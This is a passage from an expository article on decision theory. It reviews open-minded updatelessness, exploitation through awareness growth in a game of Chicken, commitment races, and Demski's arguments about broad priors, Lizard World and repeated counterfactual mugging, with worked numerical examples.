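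She then crashes, and she can see it coming. Every normal predictor would have swerved for an Alice who follows ddd, so this one must be crazy. An updateful Alice would act on that. If her policy were to answer a dare with a dare, Bayes' rule would give

P(crazy | dare) = (p × 1) / (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0) = 1

for any p above zero. She would be certain that daring costs her 10 and swerving only 1, so she would swerve, whether p had been 2.5% or 50%.

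A normal predictor foresees that an updateful Alice will swerve, so it dares. Both types now dare, so a dare is no longer evidence of either type, and the probability of a crazy predictor stays at p. But the predictor has already moved, so Alice still loses 1 if she swerves and 10 if she dares. She therefore swerves and loses 1 in every game, even if crazy predictors are extremely rare.

The table compares what each kind of Alice does after a dare. It also gives the value of her policy under the revised prior.

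| | Revised prior of 2.5% | Revised prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | dares, −0.25 | dares, −5 |
| EA-OMU | dares, −0.25 | swerves, −1 |
| Updateful | swerves, −1 | swerves, −1 |

EA-OMU does at least as well as the others in both columns by construction, because an EA-OMU agent chooses the best policy under the same prior that the table uses. Under the actual frequency of crazy predictors, an EA-OMU agent that revises its prior by a bad principle may do worse than an agent that never revises it. If 2.5% of predictors are crazy but Alice relies on the principle of indifference, she swerves and loses 1 per game, while a closed-minded Alice loses an average of 0.25.

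### Deferring to a more aware self

An open-minded Alice has two priors for time 0, the one she actually had and the one she now thinks she should have had, and she needs a reason to prefer the second. In the discussion below the original post, the authors defend this preference as a form of deference. Alice knows at time 0 that she may be missing something, so she has reason to let a version of herself who has thought of more possibilities decide what her commitments should be. On this view, she does at each point what she would have bound herself to do under the prior she now endorses, without really binding her future self to anything.

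At h₃, an open-minded Alice knows that crazy predictors are possible and that this predictor has dared, neither of which she knew at time 0. She uses the first fact to revise her prior but doesn't condition on the second, because normal predictors would exploit her if she did. As a result, she acts as she would have if she had been aware of both types from the start. With a prior of ½, a fully aware Alice would choose ds at time 0 and swerve after a dare. An open-minded Alice also swerves, but a closed-minded one never will.

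This is relevant to commitment races because an EA-OMU agent can commit early and keep thinking of new possibilities while still judging its policy from time 0. It will change the policy only in ways it would have wanted from the outset had it been more aware. This gives other parties a reason to provoke such changes, since a normal predictor gains by daring against an Alice who will swerve at h₃. Macé and colleagues accept that following the best policy leaves the agent exploitable in this way.

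The argument from deference is strongest if Alice's later self differs from her earlier self only in having thought of more possibilities. If her principles have since become worse, or if someone has manipulated them, her earlier self has less reason to defer. Alice also does no better than if she were closed-minded if she thinks of crazy predictors only after the crash.

### Whether a catch-all would be enough

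A commenter on the post objected that Alice doesn't need to revise her prior to handle any of this. She knows her model of the world is imperfect, so she can account for this when she first chooses a policy. For example, she can give some probability to a catch-all hypothesis, estimate how well each policy would do if it were true, then choose the policy with the highest expected value and keep to it.

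A catch-all can prevent some bad commitments. Suppose Alice guesses that if the predictor is of some unknown kind, always daring will get her 4.5 less on average than swerving after a dare. Against a normal predictor, always daring is better by 1. If the catch-all has a probability of 25%, always daring has an expected gain of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 and an expected loss of 0.25 × 4.5 = 1.125, so she shouldn't commit to it. The two policies are equally good when the catch-all has a probability of about 18%.

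But suppose she gives the catch-all only 15%. Always daring now gains her 0.85 and loses her 0.675, so she commits to it. Then the predictor dares, and she thinks of the crazy type for the first time. After applying her principles, she decides she should have given this type 12%, leaving 3% for the catch-all and 85% for the normal type. Against a crazy predictor, daring leaves her 9 worse off than swerving. The crazy type alone therefore lowers the expected payoff of always daring by 0.12 × 9 = 1.08, more than the 0.85 she gains against normal predictors. She should now swerve according to her new prior, even though she should still dare according to her old one.

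The authors answer that Alice can and should include a catch-all, which could reduce the risk of bad commitments. But she still has to decide what to do once she has thought of a specific new hypothesis. She can judge her policy by the prior she had when she was less aware or by the one she should have had, and these sometimes favour different actions. The authors think the second is better. The example supports them at least in showing that a catch-all doesn't settle which prior she should use.

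The commenter also appealed to *conservation of expected evidence*, the principle that an agent's current probability for a hypothesis should equal its expected future probability. If Alice expects to become more confident that the predictor is crazy, she should be more confident now. The authors reply that she has no such expectation, because she isn't yet aware of the hypothesis. She may expect to think of new possibilities without expecting them to favour one policy over another.

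A defender of the catch-all might suggest that Alice include a clause for new ideas in her original policy: "If I think of something I should have considered at the start, I'll do whatever would have been best had I considered it." She can adopt this policy at time 0 without knowing what the new ideas will be. But the clause is the open-minded rule under another description, so this version of the catch-all is no longer a rival to that rule. Alice would still have to judge at time 0 whether the clause was worth having, given that predictors might foresee it, and her catch-all would give her very little basis for judging this.

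### What the 2023 proposal leaves open

Macé and colleagues state their definitions informally. They think *generalized extensive-form games*, a formalism from economics, could make these definitions exact. In these games, a player's picture of the game can leave out moves or types of opponent, and it can change during play. But the formalism would not determine p₃, which would still depend on Alice's principles for setting priors.

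Mathematical and logical claims are a further difficulty. In one variant of counterfactual mugging, the being uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin, such as whether some distant digit of π is even. Suppose the agent first conceives of the claim at the same moment that it sees a proof. To follow EA-OMU, it would need to know what probability it should have given the claim before seeing the proof, and there is no agreed way to work this out. "Open-minded updatelessness" acknowledges this problem but says that it affects every decision theory that relies on logical priors. It also leaves open whether an updateless agent should update on proofs, and how the agent should reason about what would happen if a mathematical truth were false.

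Another open question is whether agents should be open-minded about their values. In the Chicken example, Alice loses 10 in a crash both before and after she thinks of crazy predictors. But new ideas can change what people care about. If she came to care about what happens to the other driver, she would have to decide whether to judge her original policy by her old payoffs or her new ones. The definition of EA-OMU doesn't specify which to use.

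The framework also doesn't guarantee that an agent will remain open-minded. An agent can follow EA-OMU up to some point and then decide that it would do better to commit to a closed-minded policy. Predicting when this would happen requires modeling what an agent believes about its own future beliefs, which the framework doesn't do. Macé and colleagues hope that this line of work will eventually produce concrete advice for people who oversee AI systems that might make catastrophic commitments, but the 2023 proposal doesn't offer any.

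Finally, the example assumes that seeing the predictor dare gives Alice exactly one new idea. Macé and colleagues note that she might also think her senses have deceived her and the predictor really swerved. Daring would then get her 0, so this idea supports daring, while the idea of a crazy predictor counts against it. If only one of the two occurs to her before she has to act, her choice may depend on which.

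## Opponents who choose what the agent becomes aware of

In the game of Chicken from Macé and colleagues, Alice thinks of crazy predictors only when she sees the predictor dare. The predictor decides whether to dare, so it also decides whether she thinks of them.

### How a normal predictor profits

Suppose Alice's principles would give the crazy type a prior of 30%. A normal predictor foresees that a dare will lead her to this prior and make her swerve, so it dares, and Alice gets −1 when she could have had 0. The predictor only needs to make one move that she can't explain with the types she already knows, without lying to her or throwing out its steering wheel.

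Under her revised prior, Alice still prefers this to always daring, because the crashes she avoids with crazy predictors outweigh what she loses to normal ones.

Macé and colleagues call an agent *awareness growth-exploitable* if, in some decision problem with adversaries, its criterion for choosing policies allows both of the following for some priors and some type of adversary:

1. The best policy for that type of adversary increases the agent's awareness.
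2. Against that type, the policies that are best after the awareness growth give the agent strictly lower expected utility than the policies that were best before it. The agent makes this comparison in its new awareness state.

EA-OMU, the rule of always following the best available policy under the revised prior, meets both conditions in Chicken. If Alice's policy is dds (dare in her original awareness state, but swerve once a dare has made her think of the crazy type), a normal predictor does best by daring, and this increases her awareness. For the second condition, the comparison is

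U(dds | normal) = −1 < 0 = U(ddd | normal),

where ddd is the policy of daring whatever she has thought of.

The definition applies to the agent's criterion, so EA-OMU counts as exploitable even if nobody exploits Alice in a particular game. For example, if her prior on the crazy type were 2.5%, she would dare and a normal predictor would swerve. The definition also covers only one type of adversary at a time, so the best policy on average can be exploitable. If Alice had known about both types from the start and given the crazy type 30%, she would still lose the same 1 to every normal predictor. That wouldn't count as exploitation, because the predictor's dare wouldn't have given her any new idea.

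### Why the two properties conflict

A policy is *ex-ante optimal* if it is the best one as judged at time 0. Macé and colleagues show that when an agent's awareness can grow, its policy can't always be both ex-ante optimal and unexploitable. They explain that an adversary may be able to reveal something that changes the agent's mind in the adversary's favor. Changing its mind harms the agent in the worlds where the adversary does this, but it can still be the best policy across all possible worlds.

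In Chicken, the conflict arises whenever p, Alice's revised prior for the crazy type, is above 1/10. Swerving after a dare is then the better policy, but always daring is the only unexploitable one.

This comparison assumes that Alice must settle on a definite action. She may do better if she can randomize, the predictor foresees the probabilities but not the outcome, and its payoffs mirror hers. If she answers a dare by daring 11% of the time, a normal predictor expects to lose 0.11 × 10 = 1.1 by daring but only 1 by swerving, so it swerves. Alice then loses nothing to normal predictors, and against a crazy one she loses an average of 0.11 × 10 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.99. At p = 30%, this policy is worth about −0.6, compared with −1 for swerving and −3 for always daring. It is also unexploitable, because a normal predictor no longer gains by giving her the idea.

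Randomizing removes the conflict only while p is below about one half. At p = 60%, the randomized policy is worth about −1.19, so Alice should swerve, and normal predictors will exploit her. So the general result still holds, although in this example an agent can often avoid the conflict if others can verify how it randomizes.

### Refusing to be exploited

Macé and colleagues also define a rule that prioritizes unexploitability. Under *unexploitable open-minded updatelessness* (UE-OMU), the agent accepts EA-OMU policies unless revising its policy after its awareness grows would make it exploitable. In that case, it accepts only the policies that were acceptable before its awareness grew.

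This is less rigid than ignoring all new ideas. If someone deciding whether to take an umbrella thinks of hail for the first time, no adversary benefits from the change of plan, so a UE-OMU agent can revise its policy as an EA-OMU agent would. But among the definite policies in Chicken, UE-OMU always gives the same result as closed-mindedness. If p is below 1/10, daring is the best policy anyway. If p is above 1/10, switching to dds would make Alice exploitable, so she must keep ddd.

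When p is one half, UE-OMU is worth −5 to Alice and EA-OMU −1. Macé and colleagues stress that this can matter in practice, because if Alice meets a crazy predictor, she will see it dare and think of the crazy type. By her revised prior, she should have had a policy of swerving, but UE-OMU makes her crash.

They conclude that UE-OMU gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation and that EA-OMU captures the right notion of optimality. If Alice endorses her new prior and rejects any policy that is suboptimal under it, she has to accept that some opponents will exploit her. This seems right if she has good reason to endorse the prior. The argument is less persuasive if an opponent has influenced which possibilities the prior covers, because the calculation that favours swerving then depends partly on what the opponent chose to show her.

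### Whether the commitment race returns

Kokotajlo, who described commitment races in 2019, objected in the comments on the post that open-minded agents would still race. An agent that does something others hadn't conceived of can expect them to add that behaviour to their revised priors, perhaps with substantial probability. It can therefore commit to a strange strategy that rewards the others for going along and punishes them if they don't. Once they know such strategies exist, their best policy under the revised priors may be to go along. Each agent then has a reason to make strange commitments before the others do.

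A threat works the same way. The victim doesn't update on receiving it, but gives in because the threat makes it aware of a new kind of opponent. Kokotajlo didn't see why this was any less objectionable than ordinary exploitation. He granted that a prior may be harder to influence than a posterior, because behaviour the victim had already conceived of doesn't change its prior, but he wanted to know how much of the problem this removes. His original worry also applied to updateless agents, since they can't think of every hypothesis at once and have to build up their priors over time.

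The authors replied that awareness growth creates different incentives from updating. If an agent updates on evidence, others can gain by producing evidence that it would have wanted to ignore. If it revises its prior only when its awareness grows, others can gain only by making it aware of things it would have wanted to know about at the start. They also asked why being exploited in this way is worse than being fully aware, since a fully aware agent with the same prior would swerve.

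They claimed that Alice would have wanted to swerve had she known that crazy predictors were *possible*, not had she known in advance that she would face a dare. The difference matters for threats. Someone certain to receive a threat may as well give in, but someone who only knows that threats are possible may do better with a policy of refusing, because it discourages people from making threats.

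To use invented numbers, suppose 4% of drivers throw out their steering wheels whatever they expect Alice to do, and another 16% do so only if they expect her to swerve. A policy of always daring is worth −0.4, because the 16% keep their wheels and swerve. But suppose Alice has never thought of drivers without steering wheels until she meets one, and then counts all 20% as crazy. Daring now seems worth −2, so she swerves, as the 16% intended.

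The reply to Kokotajlo therefore works only if the agent can distinguish opponents who would behave strangely under any policy from those who do so because they expect the agent to give in. Opponents of the second kind have a strong incentive to look like the first.

### Whether a revocable commitment gives up value

Another commenter objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value in the usual version of Chicken. If Alice commits first but can still change her mind, the other driver may commit too. Swerving is then her best option, but she would have done better if he had known from the start that she couldn't back down. The commenter thought revoking could help only if the opponent might be irrational, which would be a very different game.

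The authors answered that "crazy" opponents needn't be irrational, and that a decision theory should be able to deal with irrational opponents anyway. They accepted that an open-minded agent sometimes loses value to exploiters, but denied that it loses expected value under the prior it should have had.

Much of this disagreement is about how common crazy predictors are. If there are none, an Alice who swerves after a dare loses 1 in every game against a predictor that foresees it. If more than 10% of predictors are crazy, being able to revoke the commitment gains her more than it loses her. Her loss also depends on what others can foresee. If a normal predictor mistakes her commitment for an irrevocable one, it will swerve, and she loses nothing by being willing to reconsider.

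### When an opponent reveals only part of the truth

The authors' reply to Kokotajlo is less secure if an opponent can choose which of several possibilities to reveal. Suppose we extend the game with an invented third type of predictor, a *bluffer*, who always dares first but backs down if Alice dares too, in which case Alice gets 0. Suppose also that Alice can't randomize. When Alice is aware of all three types, her prior and payoffs are as follows.

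| Type of predictor | Prior | Her payoff if she answers dares by daring | Her payoff if she answers dares by swerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.80 | 0 | −1 |
| Crazy | 0.05 | −10 | −1 |
| Bluffer | 0.15 | 0 | −1 |
| **Expected value** | | **−0.5** | **−1** |

A fully aware Alice dares. So does an Alice who knows only of normal predictors, though for a poor reason.

Now suppose a dare makes her think of the crazy type but not of bluffers. She correctly estimates that a fifth of all predictors dare regardless of her policy. The crazy type is the only explanation she has, so she assigns it the full 0.2 probability. Daring now seems worth −2, and she swerves. Under the fuller prior, she loses 0.5 a game, and a normal predictor that foresaw this gains by daring.

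Everything she has learned is true, and crazy predictors are relevant to her choice. By her current prior, she would have wanted to know about them at time 0, as the authors say in their reply. But by the fuller prior, knowing about them was useful only if she also knew about bluffers. An opponent can therefore profit by telling her only part of what she would have wanted to know, and the reply doesn't rule this out.

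Alice can still lose even if she has the ratio of crazy to normal predictors exactly right. Suppose the true priors are 0.76 for normal predictors, 0.09 for crazy ones and 0.15 for bluffers. Daring is then worth −0.9, which is better than the −1 from swerving. If Alice hasn't thought of bluffers, she gives the crazy type a probability of 0.09/0.85, or about 10.6%. Daring then seems to be worth −1.06, so she swerves and loses 0.1. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, reaches a similar conclusion for a single agent with no opponent. Information can have negative value even if the agent has a correct prior about the events it is aware of, because the agent misunderstands what its changing awareness reveals.

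Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, consider a seller who can certify the quality of a product but can't certify anything false. A cautious buyer who knows what the seller could have certified takes any vagueness as bad news, so the seller reveals the true quality. The paper then adds a feature the buyer has never thought of, which makes a good product better and a poor one worse. The seller mentions the feature if the product is good and keeps quiet if it is poor. The buyer can't infer anything from this silence because he is unaware of the feature. Alice likewise can't infer anything from the fact that nobody has mentioned bluffers, because she hasn't thought of them.

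Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, find a similar pattern when a client hires a contractor without having thought of all the costs the contractor might face. If the client has overlooked only high costs, every high-cost contractor wants to mention them, because otherwise the client's terms wouldn't cover the contractor's expenses. If the client has overlooked only low costs, no contractor mentions them, because doing so would make every contractor look worse. The client would like to know about both kinds of cost but hears only about the high ones.

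### Defences

An agent could ask why someone has given it a new idea. In Francetich and Schipper's model, the client draws conclusions about the contractor from his decision to speak up. Heifetz and colleagues give another example, adapted from Ozbay, in which an announcer may tell a decision maker about states of the world she hasn't considered. At first she is sure that one state holds, and she will choose the option that is best for both of them in it. If the announcer were also sure of that state, he would say nothing, because naming a second state could only tempt her away from that option. So if he names only the second state, a cautious decision maker infers that he isn't sure of the first and chooses the option that does best in the second.

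An updateless agent can use this kind of reasoning without updating, because its policy can depend on how it got an idea. Alice could resolve to ignore any article about crazy drivers that the other driver sends her, which would leave him no reason to send one. But normal and crazy predictors both give her the idea by daring, so she can't ignore it in one case without ignoring it in the other, and ignoring it in both means daring.

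Avoiding information about the other party seems no better. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally recommended not simulating the other side until one has committed, but its author no longer thinks this makes the other side's influence easy to resist. Avoiding simulation also wouldn't help Alice, because she can see a dare without simulating anyone.

Alice could also keep part of her prior for possibilities she hasn't thought of. If she gives the crazy type 5% and leaves 15% for unknown predictors that also dare first, she will dare if she expects to lose less than about 3.3 on average by daring against the unknown ones. She would lose nothing by daring against bluffers, so an accurate estimate of that loss would lead her to the right policy. However, she has to make the estimate without having thought of bluffers.

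Randomizing helps more, if her circumstances allow it. Suppose she again answers dares by daring 11% of the time, under the same assumptions as before. With the original numbers for the three types, this policy is worth about −0.23 by the fuller prior, better than either definite policy. She would also choose it while unaware of bluffers, because with 20% on the crazy type it seems to be worth −0.4. So here she does well without having to work out what her opponent has left out.

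The remaining option is to find out what is missing. If Alice later hears about bluffers, she can revise her prior again, but this helps only if she revises the old probabilities correctly. Reverse Bayesianism preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities, so giving bluffers 15% would leave 68% for normal predictors and 17% for crazy ones. Daring would then seem to be worth −1.7, so she would keep swerving. She needs to recognize that she gave the crazy type 20% only because it was her sole explanation for dares that didn't depend on her policy.

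She also needs someone to tell her about bluffers before she acts. Neither normal predictors nor bluffers will, because both gain from her ignorance. Francetich and Schipper describe mechanisms that reward people for sharing what they are aware of. In one, from Pram and Schipper, a mediator collects everyone's reports, tells all the participants about every possibility reported, and lets them elaborate until nobody has anything to add. Payments then give participants a reason to report honestly. But such a mechanism needs a mediator that all the parties will deal with before anyone commits, and in a commitment race each party gains by committing before the mediation can happen.

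## Learning from experience when the prior is very broad

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) is about priors that include too much, unlike those of the agents discussed so far, which left something out. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, but an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) with a broad prior may never act on what it learns.

People who discuss counterfactual mugging usually give the agent a prior that matches the problem, with a fair coin and an honest, accurate predictor. Demski asks how a realistic agent would get such a prior. Presumably it has gathered enough evidence over time to be confident that it faces this problem. An updateful agent can then act on that confidence. But an updateless agent uses the prior it had before gathering that evidence, so it pays only if nothing else in that prior gives it a stronger reason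 to refuse.

This is a large assumption if the prior is broad. The Solomonoff prior, a standard theoretical example, gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more to those with shorter programs. An agent that starts from it can learn almost any computable pattern, but it also initially gives some probability to many strange worlds.

### Lizard World

In one of these worlds, intelligent lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They richly reward any agent whose policy is to act as an updateful agent would, including in worlds where there are no lizards. (They make an exception for whatever the agent does to earn this reward, since refusing the mugger on Earth in order to please lizards elsewhere isn't updateful reasoning.)

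Suppose the mugger on Earth asks for $100 and offers $10,000 if the coin lands the other way, as in Nesov's original version. Paying now has an expected value of $4,950, by the same calculation as for the smaller reward.

Let λ be the agent's prior probability of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth, and R the lizards' reward. A policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − λ) dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth λR. In Demski's example λ is one half, so the agent refuses if R is above $4,950. With a reward of $1 million, it refuses if λ is above about 0.5%.

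The agent may have lived on Earth for years and be certain that it isn't in Lizard World. An updateful agent would then ignore the lizards, but an updateless agent still weighs Lizard World at its prior probability, for the same reason that it considers the side of the coin that didn't come up in counterfactual mugging.

Other strange worlds could interfere with more ordinary decisions. If the prior includes a world that rewards people who would leave their umbrellas at home on Earth, an updateless agent may go out without one despite a perfect forecast of rain, because the best policy under the prior ignores the forecast.

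Macé and colleagues' rule for awareness growth doesn't help here, because the agent had already conceived of Lizard World at time 0. The agent could still lower λ if it found better principles for setting priors. Jesse Clifton, who helped propose the rule, pointed out in a comment on Demski's essay that the original proposal also covered revisions based on such principles.

### One coin, week after week

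Demski's other example does not depend on strange worlds. The being asks for $100, and the agent pays. A week later the being makes the same request about the same coin toss and says it will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed the other way, the being would have simulated the agent in the losing branch and paid $10,000 for each week in which the simulated agent handed over $100.

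Under the original prior, every week's payment is worth $4,950, so an agent that should pay once should pay every week. Policies of paying in only some weeks fall between always paying and never paying. Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments, values each dollar equally, and discounts later weeks enough to keep the total finite.

He suggests that by the hundredth week the agent may begin to feel foolish for giving up so much for a world that never existed. He expects the doubt to be stronger if the being uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin. One commenter would pay in every coin case but leaned towards never paying in the π case, because a world in which π had a different digit might conflict with other things the agent knows.

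Another commenter did not share the doubt about coins and was content to pay for fifty years. That would be about 2,600 payments, or $260,000 in all, for an even chance of $26 million. Demski later accepted that the example mainly persuades people who already agree with him, and he now thinks Lizard World is the better argument.

### Two conditions on learning

Demski states two conditions that a learning agent might meet. Let P₀ be its original prior, and Pₙ that prior conditioned on the agent's first n observations.

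- *Learning-UDT*: for every n there is a time tₙ such that every decision the agent makes after tₙ is the one an updateless agent with prior Pₙ would make.
- *Eventual Learning*: at each time t, the agent decides as an updateless agent with prior P_f(t) would, where f(t) never falls and grows without bound.

Learning-UDT applies to every n, including zero, so after t₀ the agent must always do what its original prior recommends. After t₁ it must also do what P₁ recommends, after t₂ what P₂ recommends, and so on. When a commenter asked why an agent couldn't follow one of these priors for a while and then drop it, Demski explained that each prior's recommendations are permanent once they take effect.

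This is impossible in the repeated mugging. The best policy under P₀ is to pay every week, but P₁ already includes the result of the toss, so the best policy under P₁ is never to pay. After both t₀ and t₁ have passed, the agent would have to both pay and refuse. Learning-UDT is therefore mainly a condition on the prior, which must not give much weight to problems in which one possible world depends indefinitely on the agent's behaviour in another.

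Eventual Learning allows the agent to stop satisfying its original prior. At any given time it has to satisfy only one prior, and as f(t) grows, that prior eventually includes each observation. In the repeated mugging, the agent eventually stops paying. In the lizard case, the evidence that the agent lives on Earth eventually enters the prior, and the lizards no longer affect its actions.

Neither condition specifies how fast the agent must learn. If f(t) = t, the agent conditions on everything immediately and is therefore updateful, yet it satisfies Eventual Learning. Demski says in a footnote that such an agent also satisfies Learning-UDT, but under the definition above it fails in the repeated mugging because it never does what P₀ recommends. He has in mind slower learning that still lets the agent pay in ordinary counterfactual muggings.

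Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that an updateless agent can fail to learn in ways that seem bad. He doesn't claim that rationality requires it, and he leaves open whether any rich prior would let an ordinary updateless agent satisfy it. A later comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that no agent can both learn and be perfectly updateless, since an agent that learns must eventually give up its ties to worlds that didn't happen. The commenter thinks agents should stick to their priors about physics but learn about logic. On that view, an agent would keep paying forever in the coin case but not in the digit-of-π case. The commenter believes that a formal version of this view implies something like Eventual Learning, but hasn't yet proved it.

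### How a lagged prior works

The simplest way to satisfy Eventual Learning without becoming updateful is to use a fixed delay. Suppose an agent ignores each observation for L weeks, so that

f(t) = 0 for t ≤ L, and f(t) = t − L afterwards.

The agent learns the result of the toss in week 1. From week 1 to week L it still uses P₀, which gives heads and tails equal probability, so it pays. In week L + 1 it switches to P₁, which takes the result into account, and stops paying.

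The being foresees this, so if the coin had landed the other way, it would have paid out for exactly L weeks. Leaving out discounting, the policy's value under the original prior is

½ × 10,000L − ½ × 100L = 4,950L dollars.

| Weeks of payments (L) | Value under the original prior | Gain if the coin favoured the agent | Loss if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,950 | $10,000 | $100 |
| 10 | $49,500 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
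| 52 | $257,400 | $520,000 | $5,200 |

An agent that never stops paying has no such limit on its losses. With discounting, the lagged agent may also keep much of the available value. If each week counts for 1% less than the one before, paying forever is worth $495,000 under the original prior, and stopping after 100 weeks is worth about 63% of that.

Now suppose the being tosses a new coin every week. In week t, the agent uses a prior updated only on observations up to an earlier week, f(t). Each side of this week's coin still has a probability of one half under that prior, so paying has an expected value of $4,950. The agent pays every week, even though it has conditioned on nearly all the earlier tosses.

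Those earlier observations may show that the being keeps its promises and predicts well, or that its coins land against the agent 99.9% of the time, in which case paying loses about $90 a week on average and the agent can stop. They can also rule out Lizard World. If the agent's original prior gave the lizards serious weight, it would not pay without that evidence. The lagged agent thus learns what kind of problem it faces while remaining updateless about the latest toss.

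A fixed delay fails if the being announces the result but waits more than L weeks before asking for the $100. By then the agent has conditioned on the result, so it refuses. The being would have foreseen this and paid nothing if the result had been different.

A delay that grows with the agent's age does better. If f(t) is half of t, rounded down, then a result announced in week n doesn't enter the prior until week 2n. An agent more than a year old would then pay a being that waits a year. But the agent would also be slower to use everything else it learned. If it first saw good evidence against Lizard World in week 500, it wouldn't act on that evidence until week 1,000.

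### Whether odd hypotheses are a special problem for updateless agents

A commenter objected that ordinary Bayesian agents have the same problem. If an agent's prior gives a high probability to a god who never intervenes but rewards people after death for avoiding apples, the agent will avoid apples all its life. The natural remedy is a sensible prior that gives such gods very little probability, and the commenter didn't see why this wouldn't also work for an updateless agent.

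Demski answered that updateful agents have more ways to deal with the problem:

- A hypothesis about gods implies something about what the agent should observe, so evidence can count against it.
- A simplicity principle gives less probability to hypotheses that need long descriptions.
- People can correct the agent's estimates of how good various outcomes are.

Evidence that the agent isn't in Lizard World doesn't change an updateless agent's policy, because the agent still weighs that world by its prior probability. Corrections don't lower that probability either. Favouring simpler hypotheses may not lower it much, because the lizards could reward behaviour in many worlds at once, and a description of them then wouldn't need to single out Earth. Demski adds that if the value of an outcome is bounded, spreading the reward over many worlds makes less of it depend on what the agent does on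 Earth. But the lizards could avoid this by rewarding only agents that refuse in every other world.

The reply is convincing for worlds that evidence can rule out, but less so for the god of the apples, who leaves no trace before death. No observation counts against that hypothesis, so the updateful agent also has to rely mainly on a sensible prior. The updateful agent can, however, dismiss Lizard World after one look around, whereas an updateless agent needs to have given it a low enough probability from the start.

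Another commenter suggested that strange worlds might cancel out, because for every world that rewards updateful behaviour there might be another that punishes it. The agent's policy would then change only if one kind outweighed the other. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, but he doubts that everything cancels. He now claims only that with a broad prior there will probably be many situations in which other possible worlds influence the agent more than its knowledge of its own world does, unless someone designed the prior to prevent this.

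The larger the rewards, the more closely the probabilities of lizards and anti-lizards must match for their effects to cancel. Suppose lizards pay $1 million for refusing the mugger and anti-lizards pay $1 million for paying him. If the lizards have a probability of 1% and the anti-lizards 0.9%, refusing gains a net $1,000 in expectation. Paying is worth about $4,900 on Earth, so the agent pays. If the anti-lizards have a probability of only 0.4%, refusing gains $6,000, and the agent refuses. With rewards of $1 billion, the two probabilities would have to match to within about 0.0005 of a percentage point for the agent to pay. There is no obvious reason for a simplicity prior to make them match so closely.

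### Whether the agent should trust its old prior

Demski presents the remaining objections as a dialogue with an imaginary Bayesian. This critic says that an updateless agent departs from what looks best in its own world only for a good reason, which is a larger expected gain elsewhere. Paying forever for one coin is correct if the coin really did have an even chance, and pleasing the lizards is correct if they really were that likely. Eventual Learning requires the agent to ignore these reasons once they are old enough.

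Demski agrees that updateless choices are best if the prior is trustworthy. But whoever writes a decision problem stipulates that the prior describes the situation well. An agent that starts with the Solomonoff prior has no such assurance, so a reason that comes from its prior may not be a good one. This point is strong in Lizard World but weaker in the repeated mugging, where nobody has given the agent a reason to doubt that the coin was fair.

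The critic also objects that abandoning the prior makes the agent dynamically inconsistent. This is true of the lagged agent. Each week after it stops paying, it gives up $4,950 by the standards it had at time 0, when it would have bound itself to keep paying. Demski doesn't dispute this, but replies that nobody has proved that updateless agents would choose not to modify themselves, and that an agent with a broad prior might well want to.

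The alternative is to keep the decision theory and restrict the prior, as Learning-UDT requires, so that it gives little or no weight to worlds that depend without limit on what the agent does in other worlds. The critic calls this delusional unless reality is restricted in the same way, and Demski grants for the sake of argument that reality isn't restricted this way.

In a footnote he compares the restriction to the common assumption that there are no *traps*, meaning mistakes an agent can't undo. Nobody thinks the world is free of traps, but an agent that might die from any experiment may be unable to explore safely, so theorists assume there are none in order to study learning. This comparison justifies the restriction as a tool for proving theorems, but it doesn't give an agent any reason to believe the restriction holds. He also suggests that an agent with limited computing power can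 believe in only finitely many connections between worlds at a time, in which case some restriction of this kind might hold without having to be assumed.

### Learning which prior is correct

Demski's deeper reason for revising the prior is that agents don't know which prior is correct. Even if people knew exactly what humans value and could build an updateless AI to pursue it, they would still have to choose the AI's prior. If the prior were too broad, the AI would give up real benefits for the sake of worlds that people don't believe in. If it included too much knowledge, the AI would turn down bargains like the mugger's that people would want it to accept.

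The critic proposes using humanity's own prior. But nobody knows exactly what that is, so the AI would have to study people to work it out. If there were two candidate priors and one would lead to disaster, people would want the AI to find out which was right and act on that one alone. The AI should therefore be updateful about which prior is correct. Demski argues that people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior they ought to endorse.

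This proposal can be written as a formula. Let C₁, C₂ and so on be the candidate priors, and let wₜ(i) be the agent's probability at time t that Cᵢ is correct. The agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

Σᵢ wₜ(i) · E[U | π, Cᵢ],

where each expectation uses the candidate prior Cᵢ. The weights change as the agent learns which prior is correct, but the candidates themselves don't take in evidence about the coin. Clifton expressed sympathy elsewhere for a similar principle, on which an agent should go by its own expectation of the values that an ideal agent would assign. He added that it is very unclear how to form such expectations.

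An obvious reply is that an ordinary prior can already contain this uncertainty, so an updateless agent needs no special rule for learning. One commenter gave the example of two envelopes, where opening one gains $100, opening the other loses $10,000, and a long computation determines which is which. If the agent has time, it does the computation and opens the envelope with the $100. Otherwise, it opens neither.

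Demski answers that this works when each hypothesis concerns only what the agent does if that hypothesis is true, but that a broad prior will also contain hypotheses that depend on the agent's behaviour in other worlds. The lizard example illustrates the difference. Suppose candidate A gives Lizard World a probability of 2% and candidate B gives it zero. The agent thinks them equally likely to be correct, and before the mugger arrives it will find out which one is. An ordinary prior that averages the two gives Lizard World 1%. The lizards pay $1 million, and they exist only if A is correct. The table gives the value of three policies under the averaged prior.

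| Policy | If lizards require refusal after either finding | If lizards require refusal only after finding A |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay the mugger | $4,901 | $4,901 |
| Never pay | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after finding B | $2,475 | $12,475 |

In the right-hand column the agent does best by learning, as it does with the envelopes. In the left-hand column it does best by never paying, so it will refuse the mugger even after finding that B is correct and that Lizard World should have had no probability. An agent that updates its weights will pay, because it then gives B all the weight.

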